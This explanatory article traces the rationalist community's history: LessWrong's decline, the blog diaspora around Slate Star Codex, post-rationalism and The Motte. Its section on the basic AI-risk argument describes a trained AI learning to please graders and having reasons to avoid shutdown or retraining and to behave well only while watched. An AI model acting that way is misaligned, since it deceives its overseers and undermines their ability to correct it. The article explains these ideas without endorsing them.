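# The rationalist diaspora: blogs, post-rationalism and the spread of AI risk arguments

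## What is the rationalist community, and what is meant by its diaspora?

The rationalist community is a movement of writers, readers and researchers that grew in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members want to reason better than people usually do, and many of them think that advanced artificial intelligence could end in human extinction. From about 2013, many of its best writers left LessWrong for their own blogs, and later for social media. People call the resulting network the rationalist diaspora. Its best-known outlet is the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist writing under a pen name. He wrote Slate Star Codex from 2013 to 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since January 2021.

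The community's name is sometimes confused with rationalism in philosophy, which usually means the view that reason, more than the senses, is the source of knowledge. The community does not hold this view, and most of its members put great weight on evidence and experiment. Gordon Seidoh Worley belonged to its Berkeley circle in the mid-2010s. In *Postrationality*, the edited transcript of a talk, he explains that he always uses the word "rationalist" and avoids "rationalism" so that nobody confuses the community with the philosophy.

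### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the Sequences

The worry about AI came before the blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. In those years he also argued on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines and other futurist subjects. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, other members' poor reasoning frustrated him. He tried to teach them some probability theory, failed, and largely withdrew to do research. When the research went more slowly than he had hoped, he decided to teach the thinking skills he believed AI safety research required, until a culture existed that could find and train researchers without him.

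The community's main teacher taught rationality partly to find people who might work on AI, which explains why a forum about cognitive bias had so much discussion of AI. That motive doesn't make the advice on clear thinking bad, and many readers used it without getting involved in AI.

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog with ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It was about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and similar faults. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* also lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an early contributor. Bostrom later wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

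In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to his own site, LessWrong, where any registered reader could post, comment and vote. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. According to Timelines Wiki, a test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February and ordinary users could post from 5 March, which explains why some histories date the forum to February and others to March.

Yudkowsky's old posts were the new site's first content. He had written them almost daily and arranged them in thematic series to be read in order, hence their name, the Sequences. Ruben Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) credits them with drawing in the forum's large community of readers and writers. They covered an odd range of subjects. In *Rat Traps* (2024), Sheon Han, a critic who discovered them as an outsider, mentions series on metaethics and quantum physics alongside one titled "How to Actually Change Your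 Mind". A forum member called Viliam, quoted by the blogger Drossbucket in *Metarationality* (2017), thought of the Sequences as a box of mental tools, including Bayes' theorem and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a job will take.

Bayes' theorem matters most for what follows. It is a rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, and its simplest form works with odds:

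new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a person gives a claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, so her estimate should rise to about 43%. Few people do this calculation in everyday life, but rationalists took from it a habit of stating beliefs as probabilities and asking how much a piece of evidence should change them. They bring the same habit to their arguments about AI.

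Between February 2010 and March 2015, Yudkowsky also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific method to magic. In *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tara Isabella Burton puts its length at nearly 700,000 words and calls it his primary means of recruiting people to the cause of preventing an AI catastrophe.

### The basic argument about AI risk

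"AI risk" here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Rationalist writers have made the case for it at enormous length, but the core is short:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at most of the work that gives people power over their surroundings, such as science, strategy, persuasion and the building of further AI.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from the goals its developers meant it to have.
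3. A system that is more capable than its developers, and has different goals, would be hard to correct.

If all of this holds, people could lose control of their future and have no way to get it back.

The claim about goals rests on how developers make these systems. They train a modern AI model by adjusting it many times towards behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than writing its goals in directly. More than one goal can lead to good scores. If human graders reward answers that look correct, a system may learn to give correct answers or to give answers that please graders, and the two can be very difficult to tell apart during training. Greater intelligence would not obviously correct the wrong goal, since a system can understand what its developers wanted and still pursue something else. Rationalists use the term "alignment" for the task of making a system's goals match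 what its developers intended.

Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and has more resources. A capable system therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained, and perhaps to behave well while people are watching. Burton writes of "hostile" and "unfriendly" AI, which fairly reflects the vocabulary ("friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's own phrase), but the argument doesn't depend on malice. It applies equally to a system that is indifferent to people and whose goal they obstruct.

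A sceptic can reject any step of this argument. Some doubt that machines will outstrip people so broadly. Others accept that they might, but expect developers to find and fix faulty goals in weaker systems long before the stakes are high. That second objection depends a good deal on how fast AI improves, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected slower growth spread over many projects, which would give people more chances to notice mistakes.

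Because the argument is a chain of claims, disagreements about each claim compound. For illustration, one person might give the first claim 80%, the second 50% if the first is true, and the third 50% if both are. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Another person might give the same claims 50%, 20% and 10%, which makes the total 1%. Both understand the argument, but their estimates differ by a factor of twenty. So when a blog post is said to have "convinced" a reader about AI risk, the reader may have come to believe the conclusion or may only have learned the argument.

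Many of the people who act on this argument are effective altruists, who try to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Their causes range from providing malaria nets to preventing human extinction. The effective altruism movement overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, though many people belong to only one of them.

### The diaspora and its borders

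The rationalist diaspora is the part of the community that scattered from its original home, the website LessWrong. According to LessWrong's own history, many core members stopped posting there around 2013, some because they had work to do offline, and prominent writers because they wanted blogs where they could develop a voice without asking whether a post fell within the forum's bounds. Han names Alexander, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser among the leading contributors who set up on their own, and dates the "rationalist blogosphere" from their leaving. The forum declined, then recovered after a relaunch in 2017, so the diaspora now exists alongside an active LessWrong, and many people write for both.

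One way to define membership is by interests. EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists Bayesian epistemology (the theory of knowledge built on the rule above), cognitive bias and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Alexander preferred to define it by acquaintance. In a 2016 passage that Alignment Forum's *Rationalist Movement* reproduces, he described people who met through LessWrong and went on to befriend, hire and date one another. He thought no single belief set them apart. He joked that rationalism is "the belief that Eliezer Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph", then said seriously that the community was a tribe, which had started with some differences from its neighbours, found a flag to rally round and developed a culture.

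The two answers give very different head counts. Someone who reads Alexander every week and worries about AI, but has never met a rationalist, counts as a member by interests but not by acquaintance. Such readers are the most interesting group when studying how arguments spread, and Alexander's blog seems to have had many of them.

*Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) reports that only 13% of the blog's commenters identified as rationalists in a survey, and that almost none of the rationalists its writer knew in person commented there. It argues that a blog by a rationalist is no more "a rationalist blog" than every blog by a Christian is a Christian blog, and that Slate Star Codex was at most like a church picnic, not a monastery. Yet almost every account of the diaspora, including the Alignment Forum's, puts Slate Star Codex at its centre. Both can be right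 if "diaspora" refers to where the writers came from, regardless of who reads them. The 13% figure covers only commenters, who are a small part of any readership, so it doesn't show how many of the other readers considered themselves rationalists.

In the replies under that post, a commenter called Watchman pointed out that a church picnic is also a form of outreach, and said that the blog had made him friendlier to rationalism than he would otherwise have been. Another, Bugmaster, complained that nobody could be a rationalist in good standing without also accepting AI risk and effective altruism. A third, Murphy, answered that some of the harshest coherent attacks on those ideas had come from rationalists. These are only three commenters, but they raise most of what outsiders and insiders still argue about: whether the blogs convert people, and whether belief in AI risk is a conclusion members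 reach or a condition of entry.

The term "rationalist-adjacent" describes people at the edge of the community. Its inventor, whom the Alignment Forum's page quotes without naming, meant people who agree with few or no rationalist positions but still enjoy the parties and read the posts. Others have since used it as a hedge, for members who have drifted from the usual views and don't want to answer for them. Hanson is hard to classify. He co-wrote the blog from which the whole community descends, and his interests make him look like a founder. But *A Postrationalist Syllabus*, by the pseudonymous Twitter writer eigenrobot, classes him as neither a rationalist nor a post-rationalist, because he belongs to an older generation and to the circle of economics bloggers at George Mason University.

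Post-rationalists are mostly former rationalists, or people close to the community, who find formal reasoning useful but think it covers only part of how people understand the world. Burton describes them as people who grew disillusioned with a culture of measurable goals and turned to ritual, religion, art and other sources for what it had left out. Many belong to a loose network of accounts jokingly called TPOT, for "this part of Twitter".

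Post-rationalists themselves disagree about whether they exist as a group. Eigenrobot opens the syllabus by declaring that post-rationalism "does not, has not, and never will exist", and then supplies a definition, a reading list and a ranking of its most important writers. The joke has some basis, because the group has no forum of its own to join, and Eigenrobot includes Slate Star Codex in the core canon while conceding that Alexander doesn't consider himself a post-rationalist.

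The origin of the word is also in doubt. Worley recalls bringing it into a Berkeley reading group that formed around 2014 or 2015, and says he almost immediately regretted coining it because it gave an excuse to people who had never learned to reason carefully. A commenter on the transcript objected that the blogger Darcey Riley had published a post on "postrationality" in 2014 and had credited the term to Will Newsome or Steve Rayhawk. The earlier origin is likelier, because Riley wrote at the time, while Worley was speaking from memory years later and replied that he had forgotten Riley's post and tends to forget such details.

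### Outline of dates

- 2009: Yudkowsky opens LessWrong.
- 2013: Alexander publishes the first post on Slate Star Codex on 13 February. Other leading writers leave the forum around the same time.
- 2017: A new team under Oliver Habryka relaunches LessWrong, with an open test version from 20 September.
- 2020: Alexander takes down Slate Star Codex in June, in a dispute with the New York Times over the use of his real name.
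- 2021: Alexander opens Astral Codex Ten on the newsletter platform Substack on 21 January. The Times publishes its article on Slate Star Codex in February.
- 2025: Alexander and four co-authors publish *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years.
- 2026: Alexander coins the label SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for the view that AI companies and their staff should stop even if their rivals carry on.

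## Why did LessWrong decline between 2013 and 2017?

LessWrong lost its posters, its readers and its newcomers at different times, so no single event explains the decline. Posting was already falling in 2011, two years before the best-known writers left for their own blogs. Readership fell later, and the slump that almost turned the forum into an archive came after 2015.

### How far activity fell

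In June 2014 a LessWrong member published *The Decline of Discussion*, which used data compiled by another member, Alexandros, to chart activity in the forum's Discussion section, where posts were shorter and rougher than in the Main section. The number of posts per month had fallen since 2011, although the trend over the latest year was less clear. Total karma, the points readers give by voting, had also fallen, but average karma per post had barely changed. If only readers had left, each post should have collected fewer votes, so the chart-maker concluded that people had stopped taking part faster than they had stopped visiting.

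The charts omit Main, where the polished essays appeared, and every post with zero or negative karma, where a hostile reception would be easiest to see. The chart-maker did no statistical analysis and gave no count of comments.

Outsiders could not easily check the readership either. According to *LessWrong web traffic data?*, a question posted on the forum, the site removed its public visitor counter in November 2013. A fuller record came out in January 2017, when Vipul Naik obtained the site's Google Analytics data and Issa Rice, in *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, described a general decline from early 2012. Adding up the daily counts in Rice's *LessWrong analytics post* for each October gives these totals:

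| October | Visits | Pageviews | Pages per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 232,000 | 770,000 | 3.3 |
| 2012 | 310,000 | 807,000 | 2.6 |
| 2013 | 255,000 | 640,000 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 241,000 | 560,000 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 208,000 | 423,000 | 2.0 |
| 2016 | 165,000 | 295,000 | 1.8 |

Between October 2012 and October 2016, visits fell by 47% and pageviews by 63%. Pageviews ended below their October 2010 level. Google estimates some of its figures from samples, so the totals are approximate, but the declines are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

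The last column is probably the best guide to how active the community was, because a regular who follows several arguments opens many pages, while someone who arrives from a search engine often opens one. "How to Be Happy", by Luke Muehlhauser, was the second most viewed post in the site's history, and nearly 90% of the visits that began at the post's main address included no other page. The number of such visits can stay steady long after discussion has stopped. This also helps explain why someone with access to the analytics commented under the 2014 charts that traffic was down only about 15% from its 2012 peak. Visits in May 2014 were only about 10% lower than in May 2012, but pageviews were 35% lower.

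The team that relaunched the site later did its own analysis, *Data Analysis of LW*. Most measures peaked around 2011, then held steady or declined slowly until what the team calls "The Great Decline of 2015-2017". Just before the relaunch, there were no new commenters. The analysis excludes posts with two or fewer upvotes and visitors who weren't logged in, who accounted for more than ten times as many page views as logged-in users.

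An explanation of the decline therefore has to account for a downturn in posting around 2011, a fall in readership from 2012, and a much steeper fall from 2015.

### Writers, jobs and life offline

Most accounts of the decline start with the writers who left. An early version of LessWrong's own history dated Yudkowsky's withdrawal to between June and October 2013 and said it prompted many others to leave for their own blogs. Later editors replaced this with an account that puts more weight on outside projects and the growing community in the San Francisco Bay Area. In both versions, the departures came too late to have started the fall in posting. They fit the fall in reading better, since pageviews dropped by 21% between October 2012 and October 2013, though some of that drop came before Yudkowsky withdrew. The leading writers may have slowed down before they left, but the 2014 charts can't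 be used to check this because they exclude the section where such writers published their main essays.

Some of those writers had taken jobs. Sarah Constantin argued in 2016 that the forum declined because its top bloggers left for new projects. Yudkowsky moved to full-time AI research at MIRI. Anna Salamon went to run the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops, and Constantin herself joined MetaMed, a medical research company. MIRI had used the forum to find people who could work on AI risk, and its recruiting drew writers away. Another commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, the two most productive newer writers after Yudkowsky, both stopped posting regularly some time after MIRI recruited them.

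A sceptic in the same thread warned against inferring a cause from the order of events, arguing that when prominent people leave, they make room for others, so someone has to explain why nobody replaced them. Constantin answered that accomplished people tend to withdraw into their own circle, leaving everyone else without examples to follow. A commenter had argued in 2014 that regulars could collect upvotes for adequate comments indefinitely, and that nothing on the site encouraged them to attempt anything more ambitious.

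LessWrong also lost people to life offline. One member, citing a friend who had lived among the Bay Area rationalists, described how CFAR's workshops turned forum users into close friends who moved to the Bay Area, shared houses, started businesses and talked on Facebook and private mailing lists. The friend had concluded that LessWrong was best seen as an archive. Others pointed out that a site that teaches people to achieve their goals should expect those who succeed to leave.

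The growth of local meetups fits the first turning point, in the autumn of 2011, better than the departures of 2013 do. When someone asked what had happened that autumn, the answer was that meetups were "ramping up around then". But nobody seems to have checked whether the people who stopped posting were the ones who went to meetups. The person who made the chart worried about the opposite effect, that meetups in smaller cities would shrink if the site stopped bringing in new people.

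### Norms, voting abuse and software

Many users blamed the way the forum treated people who posted. They complained that posters were asked whether their posts belonged there, and that standards had risen so far that material once featured on the front page was considered fit only for an open thread, the catch-all page for small remarks. One man wrote that he felt he had done something wrong after publishing in the Main section, although his post had a clearly positive score. He realised it had been a success when he looked at it again years later.

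A rising bar for posting would produce roughly the pattern in the 2014 charts, with fewer posts but about the same average score. The timing fits too, since members had been discussing the problem since 2011. But people too intimidated to post leave few traces, so the evidence comes mainly from those who spoke up, and some of it is disputed. One former regular said he had largely left after another member attacked him personally and received more upvotes than downvotes for it. The accused member denied that the criticism was unfair and linked to past exchanges in his defence.

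The norm against political argument is a weaker explanation for the decline. It came from the Sequences, so it was in force throughout the site's growth. Some members also denied that there was a ban, pointing to open debates about neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement then active online. But according to a commenter in 2016, Alexander had given the norm as one of his reasons for starting Slate Star Codex. He may have put up with it until he had somewhere better to publish.

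Voting abuse was another problem. A former moderator described a user who returned under new accounts each time the moderators banned him. He had his accounts upvote one another until they had enough karma to vote freely, then used them to downvote everything written by people he disliked. Moderators could delete an account afterwards, but they couldn't reverse its votes or search the voting records for his next account. He could make a new one in about ten seconds. A post asking whether "downvote stalkers" were driving members away appeared in July 2014, and the problem was still unsolved at the end of 2016.

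Unless the abuse began years before anyone complained about it, it can't explain the whole decline, although one reader thought it probably could. It could have made the slump after 2015 worse, because newcomers whose first posts all get negative scores have little reason to write more, and newcomers were the group that disappeared. The moderator's account is good evidence of how the abuse worked, but the number of people it drove away is unknown.

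The site's software made the abuse harder to stop. Trike Apps, a company that donated its programmers' time, maintained the code, which volunteers found very hard to change. One experienced web developer gave up after four to six hours, estimating that a trivial first contribution would take another ten to fifteen. But bad software is unconvincing as a direct cause of the decline, because many of the same readers moved to the comment section of Slate Star Codex, which several of them considered worse to use. One said he put up with an interface he hated because Alexander wrote there.

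The shift from blogs and forums to social media in these years was probably not the main cause of the decline. It should also have shrunk other blogs with similar readers, yet by late 2016 commenters were describing Slate Star Codex as far larger than LessWrong. Small talk may still have moved to social media, which would explain why commenting recovered less than posting after LessWrong's relaunch. Posting returned to about three-quarters of its historical level, but commenting did not come close, and the median post was about 1,000 words, twice as long as before. *Data Analysis of LW* suggests that people had used the old site for some of the things they now did on Facebook.

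### Lost writers or bad norms?

LessWrong's users never agreed on why it declined. Some thought its norms had driven people elsewhere. Others thought that a community gathers wherever good writing appears reliably, and that very few people can produce it, so the forum was bound to fade once Yudkowsky stopped writing there and Alexander moved. Before one attempted revival, a commenter who held this second view predicted that discussion would pick up if the well-known writers came back and not otherwise. A 2016 survey of the community also fits this view, since people asked what would bring them back mostly wrote that they wanted something worth reading.

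The lost-writers view better explains where readers went. They followed Alexander to a site with poor software and, some of them thought, worse comments. The complaints about norms better explain the early fall in posting and the lack of new writers. The two causes also reinforce each other. Writers who must ask whether each idea is suitable for the forum are quicker to start a blog, and once the best writers leave, people who find the forum's criticism unpleasant have less reason to stay.

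Activity rose after the 2017 relaunch, but either the new software or a new book by Yudkowsky could have been responsible, so the rise doesn't show what caused the earlier decline. The site started publishing the book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, only about five weeks after the software opened, and the team had requested it to attract readers.

### Whether a community needs one place to talk

By late 2015 some members doubted that the forum was worth saving. Vaniver, who was a moderator by the following year, opened a discussion called "LessWrong 2.0" by suggesting that the site's troubles came partly from things having gone "horribly right". He compared the site to a booster rocket, which lifts its cargo and then falls away. MIRI now had donors and publicity, so Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing to attract them. There may also have been only so much to say about rationality, and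 once people had said it, nobody was sure which subjects belonged on the site. Effective altruism and other causes drew readers away and contributed little writing in return.

Vaniver had already talked to MIRI and Trike Apps, and both were willing to make changes. Even so, he leaned towards closing the site to new posts and keeping it as an archive. He worried that visitors who followed an old link to a nearly deserted forum would get a false idea of what rationalists were like. Before that happened, he wanted replacements for the site's role in directing the community's attention to what mattered, teaching newcomers, and helping people find meetups.

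Anna Salamon made the opposite case on 27 November 2016. She thought the world was in serious danger and needed unusually good thinking to get through it. She believed that rationalists and effective altruists had a real chance of helping, but only if they could build on one another's work. That required a single conversation, where people could assume that others had read the same core posts and a sound objection would get an answer. LessWrong had once provided this. The diaspora still produced good essays, but it no longer had a single place where a writer could expect the whole community to see an argument and respond to it.

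Critics in the comments replied that good ideas already spread well without a central site, citing "Crony Beliefs", a recent essay that had reached the whole network from its author's blog. The answer in Salamon's defence was that an essay can reach many people without each of them knowing that the others have read it. If each rationalist independently has a 70% chance of having read an essay, the chance that a given five have all read it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so a speaker who wants to build on it must usually explain it again. An author can also ignore a good criticism without consequence if few readers have seen both the essay and the reply.

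A more basic objection was that the rationalists should not talk mainly to each other. One commenter doubted that they were wise enough to justify reading one another at the expense of outsiders, and suspected the kind of bias found in cults. Somebody answered that economists mostly cite other economists and that economics has survived. But academic economists face stronger checks than a forum of like-minded people does, including referees and rival departments. The comparison with cults also came up over AI. One reader found it hard to be excited about a "rationalist community" that had turned out to be an "AI doomsday cult", and thought war, climate change and ordinary irrationality were more pressing. Another replied that members didn't need to share the worry about AI, but did need to be comfortable around people who had it.

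The practical objections came from writers, many of whom liked their independence. One warned that if they copied their posts to LessWrong, search engines would rank the larger site's copy above the original and small blogs would lose readers. The blogger behind Putanumonit, who wrote about basketball statistics and Pokémon as well as rationality, saw a trade-off between attracting as many of the scattered writers as possible and keeping the consistent standard that had made the old forum worth reading. These objections are about incentives, which makes them harder to answer than doubts about Salamon's theory. Most of the benefit of a shared forum goes to the community, while each writer gives up an audience of his own. Salamon acknowledged this when she described posting there as a kind of civic duty.

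Several commenters thought appeals to duty would fail without someone in charge. It wasn't clear who owned the site or who could change its rules, and one proposal was to give Vaniver sole authority. Until the relaunch the following year, the revival depended on volunteers. According to Rice's daily figures, it initially raised pageviews from about 10,000 a day in the week before Salamon's essay to 14,000 in the week after. By the turn of the year they had fallen to about 10,500, though the holidays probably account for some of that drop.

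## Where did rationalist writing go, and what was gained and lost?

Most rationalist writing went to places the writers controlled. A commenter under a 2015 post, *Lesswrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star Codex*, noticed that people were leaving LessWrong for personal blogs, Tumblrs and Facebook pages, and rarely for another shared forum. On their own pages, they could write about anything, block people who wore them out and avoid downvotes.

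### The venues and their readers

The best figures come from a survey of the scattered community. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports 3,083 responses between 24 March and 1 May 2016, about twice as many as the previous survey received. The organiser asked people to pick any number of communities they were active in, and 1,950 answered.

| Venue | Active there | Share of those who answered |
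|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 10% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 9% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 8% |
| Rationalist Twitter | 59 | 3% |

A survey like this reaches only people who see the link, so any site that advertised it heavily will look bigger than it was. About 85% of respondents had not commented on LessWrong once that year, a sign of weakness that is harder to attribute to how the survey was advertised.

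Reading was even more concentrated than taking part. About 64% of those who answered the question regularly read Slate Star Codex, compared with 21% for Ozy Frantz's blog Thing of Things, 19% for Yudkowsky's Facebook page, 16% for the blog The Unit of Caring and 13% for LessWrong. Slate Star Codex was therefore the only one of the diaspora's many blogs whose writer could assume that most of the others' readers also read him. People seem to have answered honestly, since only two claimed to regularly read a fake blog that the organiser had included in the list.

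Much of the longer writing appeared on personal blogs, including those of Katja Grace, Luke Muehlhauser and Sarah Constantin. Nate Soares, who became head of MIRI in 2015, wrote self-help advice in connected series, much as Yudkowsky had written the Sequences. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, used his site to follow whole fields, and his review of 2016 covers planning in AI systems and the genetics of human traits.

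Rationalists used Tumblr for unfinished thoughts. One user said that criticism hurt less there than on LessWrong, because everybody understood that people were trying ideas out. Alexander also kept a Tumblr, apparently so that he could write posts quickly without worrying much about their quality. But a member who had joined Tumblr at the end of 2012 doubted that its rationalists were exiles from LessWrong. Most of the prominent ones she could think of had never posted much on LessWrong. They had found the community when Tumblr was a comfortable place to meet it, and had stayed.

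Facebook suited people who already knew each other. It also suited Yudkowsky, who posted there after he left LessWrong. Readers discussed Slate Star Codex in its own section of Reddit. The EA Forum ran on the same code as LessWrong, but it was for effective altruists and covered a narrower range of subjects. Its administrator thought the discussion was constructive and geared to action, but had worried from the start that a new forum would only divide an existing audience.

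### How readers kept track

Because the writing was spread over so many sites, readers needed help finding it. Many blogs linked to others in a blogroll, and LessWrong's sidebar showed recent posts from rationalist blogs. Tumblr had the Rationalist Masterlist, which people joined by writing to the user who kept it. Nobody in the 2015 discussion knew of a complete list covering every platform.

One member had started the LessWrong Digest that March, a selection of highlights from blogs outside the forum. It ran for a few weeks and lapsed in April when he was unwell. When a reader complained of feeling left behind, he promised that same night to restart it. The reader had followed the community since before LessWrong existed and wanted to see the new writing, but had no time for the socialising needed to find it.

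Another member set up r/RationalistDiaspora, a subreddit for links to everyone's posts, but it never caught on. People disagreed from the start about whether it should allow comments. Comments would help readers choose which links to follow and give every blog a decent discussion page, whatever software it used. But they would also create one more place to talk, which was the problem the subreddit was supposed to solve, and the post's author might never see them.

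All these lists depended on a volunteer with spare time, and the survey suggests that readers missed a lot. The people who answered were committed enough to fill in a very long questionnaire, but 53% had never heard of the blog by Soares, who ran the institute that the community had grown up around. The figure was 48% for Muehlhauser's blog and 34% for Branwen's site.

### The culture war thread and The Motte

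One offshoot began as an attempt to keep politics contained. On r/slatestarcodex, the subreddit for Alexander's blog, arguments about Trump, race and gender had started to crowd out everything else, so the moderators confined them to a single thread. According to Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019), the rest of the subreddit went back to subjects like medicine and cognitive science. But the thread grew to thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog.

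The thread's moderators removed spam, slurs and abuse, and let people argue for almost any opinion if they did it civilly. Participants described it as the only place online where they could discuss such subjects with people who disagreed with them. Critics said it was full of bigots and neo-Nazis. In Alexander's annual reader survey, 51% of the thread's participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Only about 14% had a favourable view of Trump. On the right, libertarians and neoreactionaries were more common than ordinary conservatives, and 7% of all participants identified as alt-right.

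Those figures are for participants rather than comments, and a few prolific posters can set the tone of a forum whose membership is evenly split. Alexander checked only ten random comments (four neutral, three left-wing, three right-wing), and he admitted that he rarely read the thread. His survey is good evidence against the claim that only the far right took part, but it doesn't show what the thread was like to read.

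The subreddit's enemies targeted Alexander because he was the person they could reach, although he had neither created it nor owned it. Some of them posted his real name on Twitter or told his friends to drop him. One rang the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired. He conceded that his own opinions had provoked part of this. In *De-sneering my life*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a milder experience from the same years. He spent hours every week reading a forum where, by his count, two thousand Reddit users hated him, and was much happier once he stopped.

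Alexander had what he called a nervous breakdown, and that October he asked the moderators to move the thread somewhere without his blog's name on it. He had also come to think that the blog could do some good on AI, effective charity and the reform of science, and that a harassment campaign would make this harder. Several moderators objected that most of the thread was harmless and that giving in would reward the harassers. Nine moderators and other interested people voted 5 to 4 to close it.

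The thread reopened in early 2019 on a new subreddit, r/TheMotte, where the top post had 4,243 comments after a week. The name comes from "motte-and-bailey", the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's term for making a bold claim and then retreating to a safer one when challenged. The motte is the easily defended castle keep, and the bailey is the more desirable land around it. Members are supposed to stay in the motte, claiming only what they can defend.

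More splits followed, which one member outlines in *Thought this would be useful*, a discussion on The Motte's present site. The subreddit CultureWarRoundup leaned further right, though the member thinks it split off mainly over how people should argue. TheSchism broke away openly over politics. Data Secrets Lox, a separate forum, formed in summer 2020, mostly out of Slate Star Codex's open threads and its subreddit.

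In 2022 The Motte left Reddit for its own site. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 244* attributes the move to worries about censorship and reports 1,766 comments in the new site's main weekly thread. Joseph Reagle's *Community fission*, a set of class slides on groups that left Reddit, quotes the announcement by the moderator ZorbaTHut, who complained that Reddit had just removed a comment about the meaning of different kinds of parentheses.

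Independence brought The Motte new problems. *The Motte and the future*, written just after the move, reports that members worried about where newcomers would come from, and complains that good writing was still buried in threads of thousands of comments. Within days, another member protested that almost nobody was left to argue against the reactionary posts. One explanation was that left-wing members had less reason to leave Reddit, which rarely removed their opinions. A forum that offers refuge from moderation will mostly attract people silenced by moderators elsewhere, whatever its founders intend. Another member blamed newcomers who had never learned The Motte's habits, took any challenge as an attack and made wild claims without evidence.

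Reagle's slides also cover r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that left Reddit for its own site. Savvas Zannettou, one of the researchers who studied that move, said its users became more toxic and radical afterwards. Nobody seems to have measured The Motte in the same way, so the evidence that it declined comes from complaints by its own members, who may hold it to a higher standard than outsiders would. The Motte has at least survived, and members were still posting in its weekly thread in early 2026 (*Culture War Roundup for the week of February 9, 2026*, 2026).

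### Gains and costs

The rest of the diaspora also gained the freedom to say things that LessWrong discouraged, though The Motte is an extreme case. A commenter in the 2015 discussion said that every vote on his LessWrong comments over the past month had been positive, and he took this as a bad sign. He had plenty of controversial opinions, but he now posted them under Alexander's essays, where nobody could vote on them.

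Dispersal also brought in readers. The EA Forum's administrator noted that Alexander's articles were getting thousands of shares and that the New Statesman had republished his work, and he thought the blog should continue unchanged. Some of those readers went on to LessWrong, which 12% of respondents to the 2016 survey had discovered through Slate Star Codex. The audience may also have become a little more mixed. Women made up 11.9% of respondents in 2014 and 16.2% in 2016, and *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis* suggests that the share rose because the later survey reached beyond LessWrong. That is plausible, but two surveys with such different reach can't show that any one group changed.

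Separate venues let people choose the parts of the culture they liked. One commenter preferred effective altruism because it came without LessWrong's side interests, such as polyamory and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). When the 2016 organiser asked what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong, 31% wanted less about AI and 13% wanted more. A reader tired of AI could follow Alexander for his essays on medicine, but would still occasionally see his posts on AI.

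The main worry in the 2015 post was that people who could become good bloggers had less reason to try. Anyone could publish on LessWrong, but newcomers to Slate Star Codex could only comment. The post raised the possibility of Alexander opening his blog to other writers, which a critic described as asking him to hand over his private property for the public good. Others told people with unpublished drafts to start a blog and stop worrying about karma. A new blog gave them a place to publish but no readers, whereas an unknown writer's first post on LessWrong appeared before a large audience that already cared about the subject.

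The survey partly supports Salamon's complaint that writers could no longer assume everyone had read the same core posts. One in ten respondents in 2016 had never heard of the Sequences, and the share who reported having read all or nearly all of them fell from about 28% in 2014 to 23%. The number of these readers rose slightly, from roughly 430 to 490, but the 2016 survey was much larger, and newcomers now outnumbered them by more.

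Good replies also got lost. One commenter said that Alexander's posts often attracted strong criticism in the comments and that he usually ignored it. That might have happened on LessWrong too, but members there could at least vote a good objection to the top of the page, where later readers would see it.

The diaspora was probably better than the forum for spreading ideas, since a blog with a distinct voice reaches more people than a message board with its own jargon. But AI risk also required people to work on a hard problem together, and the diaspora was worse for that.

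### Cross-posting and the relaunched forum

A 2015 proposal tried to keep the advantages of both. Every member would have a personal blog on LessWrong, where they could ban people or turn off downvotes, and readwould nominate the best posts for a shared front section. This required a lot of programming, and nobody had the authority to order it until 2016 and 2017, when Vaniver became what LessWrong calls "benevolent dictator for life" and authorised Oliver Habryka to build the new site.

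The relaunch gave newcomers an active open forum again, but the diaspora's writers kept their own blogs. On LessWrong's wiki page about the community, last properly edited around December 2017, Slate Star Codex still ranked above every other site for engagement. Many writers now cross-post, publishing on their own sites and putting a copy on LessWrong, which had carried copies of some of Alexander's essays even before the relaunch. Cross-posting removes much of the old conflict of interest, because writers can keep their own subscribers and still show their arguments to the people most likely to find the flaws. But each copy collects its own comments, so a subscriber who reads the piece by email may never learn that someone on LessWrong has refuted it.

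## How did Slate Star Codex become the leading rationalist blog?

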